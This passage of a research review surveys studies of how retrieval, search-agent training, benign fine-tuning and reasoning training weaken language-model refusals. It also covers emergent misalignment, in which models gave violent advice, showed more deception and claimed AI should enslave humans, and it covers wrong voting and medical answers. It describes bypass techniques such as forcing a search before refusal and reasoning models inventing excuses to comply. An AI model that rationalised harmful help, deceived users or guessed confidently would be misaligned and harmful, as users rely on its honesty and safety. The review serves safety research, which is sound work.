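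Further results suggest that screening pages would not solve the problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 18.8% of the warning pages as unsafe. In another test, with six of the models and pages of every kind, the researchers replaced each page with a factual summary of at most 400 words. The average rise in harm over the baseline fell from 0.92 to 0.58, so about two-thirds of the effect remained after most of the text was removed.

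### How related text could help a model recall

Nawal and colleagues propose that a page about a subject brings out related knowledge from the model's weights, whatever position the page takes. They call this explanation topical activation. The page could help the model recall something it otherwise could not, or it could make the model more willing to state something it can already recall, which is the possibility the replaced-word test concerns.

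Research on harmless questions supports the idea that related text can aid recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer simple factual questions with or without writing out their reasoning first. They took the facts a model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recalled more correct answers than it did when given meaningless text of similar length.

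In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly. It gave the right name when the prompt listed the kings before him, but not when the prompt contained filler. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me think" raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions. Irrelevant text can therefore help, so an experiment on warning pages needs to compare them with unrelated pages of similar length.

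In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and an incomplete set of related facts, none of which contained the answer. They trained the models to write the missing facts for a second model, which then tried to answer the question. A language model judged more than 80% of the added facts to be true, useful and impossible to derive from the supplied ones. More than half were facts that the model writing them had failed to give when asked directly. Because the models were trained for this task, the results are weaker evidence about what an ordinary prompt would do.

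*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models could recall 10–20% of the tested facts only after reasoning. If the same is true of dangerous facts, direct questions may underestimate a model's knowledge of them. A warning page might then help Qwen 7B recall what it needs to answer some requests that it could not answer even with its refusals disabled. But none of this research tested dangerous knowledge, and the page may instead have supplied the missing material.

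### Smaller effects in closed models

Nawal and colleagues ran the warning-page test on six closed or commercially hosted models, leaving copyright requests out of the average. The average harm score rose in all six. It rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's baseline average was 1.00, which means it refused every request, so a rise of 0.07 still leaves it refusing nearly all of them. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026.

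Warning pages lowered the harm score for copyright requests by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models. Including these requests, which were left out, would have turned the average rise into a fall in at least three models. The researchers argue that the pages were not really on topic because they discussed copyright enforcement rather than the requested works. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the requests out, but the averages for the open models include them.

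The copyright results also show a page suppressing output that a model would otherwise produce. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by 3.38 when it received a page about enforcement. The scale starts at 1, so its average without a page must have been at least 4.38, which means it evidently complied with most of these requests. The page may have supplied a reason to refuse, or it may have contained nothing relevant for the model to use.

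### Prompts rich in subject matter, without retrieval

If the subject matter of a page weakens refusal, the same text should have a similar effect when a user puts it in the prompt. Nawal and colleagues tested something close to this by putting the page's text in the prompt, with no tool. The average harm score was 2.47, compared with 1.80 without a page and 2.66 with the tool. Most of the rise seen with the tool therefore did not require retrieval. But the 2.47 average covers both warning pages and pages that gave instructions, and the paper does not report a separate average for pasted warnings.

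Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, also tested long texts in the prompt. They collected web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions designed to draw unsafe answers about them. In a sample of 400 cases, they compared the relevant document with an irrelevant document of the same length, random words of the same length, and no document. All four models they tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, were least safe with the relevant document. Irrelevant documents and random words had similar effects.

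The GPT-4o models' safety fell sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text and changed little as more was added. The Llama models' safety kept falling as the text grew longer. For GPT-4o, the subject of the text therefore seems to matter more than its length. However, many of the documents may have contained the harmful answer. The instructions were also written to go with the documents, and included requests to summarize or rewrite them, so the instructions may have made less sense with other texts.

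Neither experiment separately tests a prompt with detailed on-topic material but no harmful content or retrieval. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that such a prompt would make some models reveal more of what they know. The effect may be small or absent in many models, since on-topic articles that didn't contain the answer clearly raised judged harm in only one of the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

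Alarming words in the request itself can have the opposite effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that a single word can make small open models refuse a harmless request. Replacing the most sensitive word in harmful requests also lowered refusals, but raised the harmfulness of responses by at most 0.04. A prompt packed with such words might therefore draw more refusals than a plain request. Which effect is stronger may depend on the position and purpose of the words, because a word in a request helps show what the user wants, while the same word in a safety notice is background.

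Researchers could test whether warning pages lead a model to reveal what it already knows by pasting the pages into the prompt, without giving the model any tools. They could try each page once intact and once with the subject words replaced, then check whether each harmful detail in an answer was on the page.

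## Models trained further to search, to reason or on narrow data

Companies often take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further to make it better at searching the web, solving mathematics problems or handling a particular customer's work. This training can greatly weaken the model's refusals, even though the companies don't intend it to and the training data usually contain no harmful requests. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions.

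### Training a search agent to give correct answers

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B without search, as a search agent, and as a search agent with further training. The agent could search a copy of Wikipedia up to three times per request, receiving three documents each time. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on about 79,000 harmless trivia questions. It earned a reward when its answer exactly matched the reference answer and received a small penalty for bad formatting, but safety did not affect the reward. In another version, they added rewards for responding safely to harmful requests.

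The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model labeled harmful on three sets of requests, along with accuracy on a trivia test. StrongREJECT is Souly and colleagues' set of forbidden requests, and RRB is a larger set of mostly plain requests. The WildTeaming prompts use tricks such as role-play to get past refusals.

| Set-up | StrongREJECT | RRB | WildTeaming | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
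| No search | 14.3 | 16.2 | 81.7 | 39.2 |
| Documents supplied with every request | 51.0 | 44.3 | 87.3 | 48.8 |
| Search agent, no further training | 27.3 | 29.1 | 83.9 | 45.5 |
| Search agent trained for correct answers | 36.3 | 32.4 | 87.3 | 54.9 |
| Search agent trained with safety rewards too | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 54.9 |

The search tool nearly doubled the harmful rate on StrongREJECT, much as search lowered refusals in Yu and colleagues' agents. Training for correct answers then raised the rate to about two and a half times its level without search. The search tool's effect varied by model. With search, the rate fell from 8.8% to 7.9% for Qwen 2.5 14B and rose from 1.9% to 11.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

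Without search, the model already gave harmful answers to 81.7% of the WildTeaming prompts, which left little room for the tool and the training to raise the rate. The gap between 14.3% and 81.7% suggests that the wording of a request mattered far more for this model than whether it could search, although the request sets also differ in content.

The comparison does not include the trained model without its search tool, so it can't show whether the training made the model more likely to answer from its weights or only more likely to search.

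### Searches, documents and safety rewards

On the two sets of plain requests, answers were least harmful when the agents did not search and most harmful when the agents wrote at least one unsafe query. This is weak evidence that searching caused the harm. An agent that refuses immediately has no reason to search, so the answers without a search probably include many of the refusals.

Zhan and colleagues obtained better evidence by filtering the trained agent's searches. Blocking every unsafe query lowered its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents from the search results lowered it only to 35.2%. Unless the filters missed many unsafe queries or documents, most of the harmful answers did not depend on an unsafe document. Their content came from the weights, or from harmless documents that the model put to a harmful use, as in An and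 colleagues' experiment.

The safety rewards worked much better than the filters. Under a scheme based on safe-completion training, an unsafe answer scored −1.5 and a safe one scored from 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it was. The agent also received a small reward for each safe query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. After this training, it searched on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 68.6%.

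The agent was therefore answering nearly all of these requests from its weights alone, as the original model did without search. Yet the original model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of them, and the retrained agent to 0.2%. The training was not designed to remove dangerous knowledge, so the agent most likely still had it but withheld it more often.

Training without the rewards and penalties for queries gave a harmful rate of 5.8%. When the credit for helpfulness was also removed, the rate was again 0.2%, but the agent almost stopped searching on harmful requests, and the average helpfulness of its safe answers was 1.61 instead of 2.65 on the four-point scale.

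These results may somewhat overstate the improvement in safety. The same judge model supplied the safety rewards and measured the harmful rate, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The harmful requests used in training also came from the WildTeaming collection, so the fall from 87.3% to 1.9% on that test is less surprising. The harmful rate fell less for the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT and from 88.6% to 48.9% on WildTeaming. In the conference version of the paper, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) claim an average reduction of 70%, compared with 90% in the other version.

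### Refusals that depend on coming first

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training for correct answers left refusals of ordinary harmful requests intact. They trained four Qwen and Llama models to search and had a judge score their responses from 0 to 100 (safest). The search-trained models' refusal scores were within one point of the originals', at about 92 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. The models often declined a request and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. Llama's refusal score overstates its safety, because after the training it wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web.

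The researchers then used a short instruction, or a few words supplied as the start of the response, to make the models search before they could refuse. The search-trained models now tended to write several harmful queries in a row, each about a different step of the crime, while the original models more often searched for something safer and stopped. Safety training mostly affects how a response begins, so a search that comes before the usual refusal may bypass much of that training.

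Query safety fell by up to 68.6% for the Qwen models and 69.6% for Llama. Yang and colleagues describe these drops as relative to the original models in one place, but elsewhere they appear to compare search-trained models with and without the early search. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop came from the training. The safety of the whole response fell less, by at most 31.8%.

The original models were also vulnerable when they searched first, and search training made this weakness worse. In a later experiment, apparently with the models still searching first, the original Qwen's queries averaged only 36.1 out of 100 for safety, and the original Llama's averaged 27.6.

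### Queries that repeat the request

Rewarding a model for correct answers favors search queries that closely match the question. If the question is "Who built the first Eddystone lighthouse?", a query that repeats those words will probably find a page with the builder's name and earn the reward, while a query about the dangers of building lighthouses probably won't. Over thousands of questions, training strengthens the model's tendency to search for exactly what the user asked.

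For a harmful request, the same habit produces a harmful query. Searching for the legal consequences of a crime instead is a safe response, but the models were trained only on ordinary questions, such as trivia, where redirecting the search would be a mistake. When the models had to search first, their queries became closer in meaning to the harmful requests. Similarity (where 1 means the same meaning) rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama.

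The details of the reward also encouraged searching. A correct answer earned 1.0 if the response followed a set format that included a search, and 0.8 otherwise. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.3 if the documents contained the correct answer and 0.2 if they did not. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while query safety after an early search fell.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. For each original model, they compared activations at the start of harmful and safe queries and took the average difference as a direction. Steering each model along its direction raised average query safety from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama, so the direction partly controls what the models search for.

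During search training, the activations moved steadily toward the harmful end of this direction, and after 200 steps they were about 2.5 times as far along it as in the original models. The researchers conclude that the training shifted the models along a direction they already had, without creating a new one. In Qwen, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, which may be why ordinary refusals persisted.

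One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a query's activations lean toward the harmful end. In tests, this restored query safety to its original level with little loss of accuracy. Although the training questions were all harmless, about 10% of Qwen's training queries and 14% of Llama's leaned slightly toward the harmful end, which was enough for the penalty to have an effect.

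The experiment's control cannot show whether penalizing some other direction would also help. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a random direction, and query safety did not recover. But none of the roughly 30,000 training queries leaned toward the penalized end of that direction, so the penalty never applied and the control was in effect training without a penalty. They also measured the recovery with the same kind of early search they had used to find the problem, so a different attack might still work.

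### Conflicting results for two algorithms

Both teams used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions to judge how much each token helped. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the average. It then gives every token in an answer the same credit, including those in its search queries.

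Yang and colleagues found that GRPO harmed query safety more than PPO did, probably because GRPO reinforces every part of a successful answer, including queries that copy the request. Zhan and colleagues instead found that PPO did more harm. Their agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 27.3% before training. With only correct answers rewarded, it rose to 36.3% after PPO and fell to 20.0% after GRPO.

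The results are not directly comparable because the teams measured different things in different conditions.

| Setting | Zhan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the result measures | Harmful answers to ordinary requests | Safety of queries after an early search |
| Strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.01 for PPO, 0.05 for GRPO | 0.001 for both |
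| Searches allowed in training | Up to 3 | Up to 2 for PPO, up to 4 for GRPO |
| Reward for a wrong but well-formatted answer | None | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The penalty for drifting is probably the most important difference in the training. The algorithms in effect maximize this quantity:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behavior, including its refusals. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO unstable, so they set β to 0.05, 50 times the value Yang and colleagues used. They report this value for training with safety rewards, but probably also used it when training without them.

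A strong penalty could explain why GRPO did no damage, but not why it made the agent safer than before. The agent's safe answers also became less helpful (1.96 on average, against 2.19 before training), so it may have started to refuse more readily or give shorter answers. Yang and colleagues' comparison is also flawed, because their GRPO models could search up to twice as many times in training as their PPO models. Neither experiment shows that one algorithm is inherently safer.

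### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Further training can weaken refusals even when it has nothing to do with search. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets. None of the models could search. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

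The type of training data greatly affected how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests. Three of the sets contained general instructions with helpful responses, and one of these was about programming. After training on 1,600 examples from any of the three, the model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, up from 0.7%. After training on the same number of math word problems or medical exam questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. When asked how to rob a bank, for instance, it refused after training on math problems but began a numbered plan after training on one of the instruction sets.

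These figures come from LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all of Llama's weights on the instruction data raised compliance to between 53.5% and 84.4%.

General instruction data may do more damage because its examples look more like harmful requests. Both are requests for help with a task, and in the training data the helpful answer starts immediately. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tests a related idea by training models to answer harmless requests that they had wrongly refused, and examines when this also leads them to answer harmful ones.

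However, training on math problems can also make models less safe. It raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one of Cao and colleagues' models, OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same collection of math problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, which was almost unaffected in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The outcome evidently depends on how the training is done as well as the data. Even repeated runs with the same model and data differed in compliance by up to 26 points, so a result from a single run could be misleading.

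The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make this distinction from the original models' activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the user's request, the classifiers were still at least 97.7% accurate in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

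Just before the answer began, the gap between activations for harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Across the 138 versions, the gap shrank more where compliance had risen more. This is a correlation, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harm at the end of the request and refusal just before the answer.

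Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that further training on as few as 100 harmless examples can disrupt the connection between a model's internal representation of harm and its output. A few safety examples restored refusals, which suggests that the model still had that representation.

### Reasoning that leads to compliance

Some reasoning models generate justifications for helping with a harmful request, then help with it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or programming problems. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%.

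The models made excuses for the request in their reasoning before 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. In one case, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, although nothing in the request suggested this. Other models treated a question as hypothetical or as meant for a story. The researchers found no phrases typical of these excuses in one model's training data, so that model did not simply copy the excuses from its examples.

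The models usually identified the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of the cases with excuses, they also identified the harm in their reasoning, and when asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses contributed to the harmful answers by having a model rewrite each sentence that contained an excuse until the excuse was gone. In 102 examples, the original sentences shifted the tested model's activations toward compliance and weakened its internal representation of harm, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. Strengthening that representation after an excuse often led the model to refuse. But many harmful answers involved no excuse, so excuses are only part of the problem.

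The rate of harmful outputs depends on how it is measured. Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). They measured a rate below 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B without reasoning training, while Zhan and colleagues, who used a different judge and instructions, measured 14.3% for the same model on the same requests. The rise within Yong and Bach's experiment is too large for such differences to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

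Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found much smaller differences in newer models. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model that lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the rise in the largest model was not statistically reliable. Since writing out its reasoning made a given model only slightly less safe, most of the effect that Yong and Bach found probably came from the training.

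Latif and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B with the same pretraining. The reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary chat version. The two also differed in other parts of their training, so the gap may not be due to reasoning. Both were much safer than the pretrained model, which gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, so a model trained to reason can still refuse fairly reliably.

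Developers may need very little safety data to make these models refuse harmful requests. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 reasoning problems used to train one of their models, then retrained it. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and performed as well as before on mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the reasoning still contained excuses for complying, but the model refused anyway.

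The effects of reasoning training also depend on the method. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, training on written examples of reasoning, and training on the output of a stronger model. Training on written examples changed the models' earlier behavior most. It made their output more toxic but also made them refuse more harmless requests, so a general loss of refusals does not fully explain the damage.

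### Bad examples that spread to other subjects

Training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time, compared with never for the original model, and included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

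The model did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind an answer. Giving someone insecure code without warning looks malicious, and the model may generalize that malice to other subjects.

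Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests complied with them without becoming broadly misaligned. A developer who tested only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Other narrow data has similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of questions on other subjects after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

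Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 such data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

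Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. Deception was most often the behavior with the largest increase. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased least, with no model scoring above 0.176. Refusal rates changed by only a few points on average, which again suggests that this kind of training does not mainly work by removing refusals. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect lower-quality answers rather than a greater tendency to cause harm.

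Low rates of misalignment should be compared with the rates in models trained on harmless data. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. These models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, about as often as some models trained on insecure code in other experiments. Domingues and colleagues made such comparisons for 12 of their 13 data sets by training models on good answers to the same prompts. Bad behavior barely increased in these models, so the bad answers probably caused the large increases in their other models.

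The effect of narrow training also seems to depend on the model's state beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before training could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterward. Like training to search, narrow training may partly amplify tendencies the model already has.

The two most recent models in Domingues and colleagues' test had the lowest scores, whereas Betley and colleagues had found the strongest effect in the newest model they tested. Newer models may be more resistant, but the evidence is weak. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA training was applied to only some of its components, which may explain why it hardly changed. Gemma 4 31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

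## Wrong and dangerous answers to sincere questions

A person who asks a chatbot how to register to vote or how to treat a toothache wants a correct answer, and a false one can cost them their vote or damage their health. The harm comes from the model's mistake, not from accurate knowledge in the wrong hands, and it requires neither a failed refusal nor emergent misalignment. The share of questions that get a wrong answer depends on how often the model answers and how often its answers are wrong:

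P(wrong answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is wrong, given that it answers)

A model can mislead fewer people either by answering more accurately or by declining more questions. Many tests report only how often a model misleads people, so they don't show which of the two caused an improvement.

### Voting questions in 2026

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on questions about voting in ten states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot, and 5 leading questions based on disputed or false claims. In June 2026 they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. Analysts compared the responses to the ordinary questions with answers compiled from official sources.

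In English, 71% of these responses were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter might need, and about one in eight contained false information, either because they were outdated (6%) or wrong in some other way (6%). Some errors were serious. Models suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, only 55% of responses were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

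OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once, so the differences among those four may be due to chance.

The wording of a question affected what the models mentioned. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. Of 12 responses to direct questions about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 explained it.

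The error rates probably overstate how often voters nationwide get false information, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. They also accessed five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards in the products voters use. For example, OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it will show voting information from a partner, Democracy Works, to people who ask about registration or polling places.

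Other tests have produced very different error rates. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers in 2024 rated about half of chatbots' answers to voters inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 produced the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

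By contrast, *AI and Elections* (2026), from the US organization States United, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's AI search summaries in autumn 2025, but none in early 2026. However, the later test covered three states instead of six, and partway through it Google began replacing many of its summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT also left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and the report did not count these omissions as errors.

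### Search available and search used

De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models with web search switched on, so their results do not show how often the same models would be wrong without it. But a model with a search tool can still answer from its weights. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, six models used web search in at most 3.2% of cases, probably because the relevant guideline was already in the prompt.

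In the voting test, the researchers assumed that a model had probably not searched if its response had no citations. Only a third of these responses were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. This suggests that answers from the weights alone were much worse, but the models determined when to search. The questions they answered without searching may have differed from the rest, and the weaker models may have searched less often. Separating these explanations would require a baseline with retrieval turned off.

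### Cancer questions with and without documents

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. Each model answered once with no documents as a baseline, once from Google search results, and once from the website of Japan's official Cancer Information Service. The official site covered half of the questions. The other half were on subjects that people had raised on a public question-and-answer site.

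A clinician reviewed every response and consulted a more experienced physician about unclear cases. They counted a response as an error if it invented something, such as a hospital, or made a false or unsupported claim that risked medical harm. The last column of the table is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model and source | Questions answered, of 62 | Errors, as a share of all questions | Errors, as a share of answers |
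|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no documents | 62 | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4, Google results | 30 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4, official pages | 22 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 62 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 50 | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, official pages | 30 | 3% | 7% |

The official pages nearly eliminated errors. Google results also appear to have cut GPT-4's errors by almost two-thirds, but much of that drop came about because GPT-4 declined to answer more than half of the questions. When it answered, it was wrong 27% of the time, compared with 37% without documents.

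Google results did not reduce errors on subjects the official site did not cover. GPT-4 made errors in 6 of its 16 answers to these questions with Google and in 11 of 31 without documents, about the same rate. GPT-3.5 made errors in 11 of 22 answers with Google and 10 of 31 without. These samples are small, and the models may have answered a different mix of questions in each condition. But many of the questions concerned unproven remedies, and the researchers suspect that the web pages themselves contained misinformation.

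*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 200 medical questions, with and without documents from a medical collection. Half were patients' questions and half were in the style of a medical licensing exam. Medical experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factually correct without the documents and 62% with them. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5% with the documents, too small a change to mean much. Both models are now old, and better retrieval does not guarantee better answers from newer ones.

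Only 21.8% of the passages the search retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When the passages lacked a necessary fact, the models were less likely to include it, although they had often supplied it from their weights without documents. Kim and colleagues then improved the searches and filtered out irrelevant passages. In a separate test of nine models, every model had higher average accuracy with these changes than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest still did no better than without documents.

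*When Retrieval Helps* (2026) compared a mental-health model with and without retrieval. Retrieving documents for every question made the answers more specific but lowered their overall quality, and more of them were flagged for giving medical advice.

### How dangerous the medical errors are

Nishisako and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity. An invented hospital wastes a patient's time, but a claim that a certain mushroom works against cancer might lead someone to delay treatment. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* found the greatest potential for harm in answers about home remedies, where models suggested substances that could damage teeth.

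Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how severely models' medical advice could harm patients. They used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the model, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model's advice.

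More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A check for false statements would miss these. Four commercial tools that retrieve medical documents had the lowest error rates, but they differ from the general models in other ways, so retrieval may not be the reason. The questions came from doctors, who usually give more of the relevant details than patients do.

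### Knowledge that stops at a cutoff

Pretraining text ends on a date called the training cutoff, and a model without search has no information about later changes unless the prompt includes it. Suppose a museum closes on Mondays for thirty years, then switches to Tuesdays in March 2026. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 was trained on hundreds of pages that list Monday as the closing day. When a visitor asks in June 2026 which day the museum is closed, the model answers Monday with high confidence, and the visitor arrives on a Tuesday and finds it closed. The pages were correct when people wrote them, and the question contains no sign that the schedule has changed.

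A later cutoff might not fix this. Even if the training text included three pages from April 2026 with the new schedule, pages with the old schedule would still outnumber them by a hundred to one. Search may not fix it either, because old pages stay online.

Errors like this occurred in the voting test even though search was on. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary from August 4 to July 21, but Muse Spark gave the August date. A voter who relied on it would have missed the election by two weeks. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most trouble with dates. A fifth of its English responses were outdated, and 36 of its responses across both languages gave 2025 as the current election cycle.

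Five of the six models also gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mail ballot whose signature does not match the one on file. Their answers put it at five business days after the election, but for 2026 the law allows five calendar days. Election Day is November 3, so the deadline is Sunday, November 8, not Tuesday, November 10, as it would be under the old rule. The temporary rule already applied to the 2024 elections, so most of the models had probably trained on text written after it took effect. The older rule may have been more common in that text, or in the pages the models found.

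### Guessing rewarded by training and tests

When a model doesn't know a fact, it often invents an answer instead of saying so. Nishisako and colleagues told their chatbots to admit when they did not know something, but without documents to consult, both models answered all 62 questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both training and testing encourage models to invent answers.

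Some facts follow patterns that a model can learn in pretraining, such as the spelling of a plural. Others are arbitrary, such as the deadline for an absentee ballot in a particular state. If the training text rarely or never mentions an arbitrary fact, the model cannot distinguish it from plausible alternatives, such as other dates, and will sometimes state a false one.

Post-training could teach the model to express doubt, but developers compete on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer expects 0.2 points for guessing and 0 for admitting doubt, so the best strategy is always to guess. If a wrong answer instead cost c points, the expected score for a guess with probability p of being right would be:

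p − c(1 − p)

Guessing would then raise the expected score only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). The model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, and more than 75% sure when the penalty is three points. A test could set a high penalty for questions about drug doses and a low one for film trivia. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the tests that dominate public rankings, because adding a few new tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

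The explanation fits models' tendency to answer without adequate knowledge, but rewarding caution has drawbacks. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, and a model that gives no answer whenever it is unsure would omit more. Penalties also cannot correct a model that is confidently wrong, as in the museum example.

### False premises in the question

People also ask questions that assume something false. If someone asks what year Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the correct response is that he won only one. A model that simply continues the conversation may supply a year.

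Post-training can make wrong answers more likely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes research showing that people who rate models' answers prefer those that agree with them. Developers train models on these ratings, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

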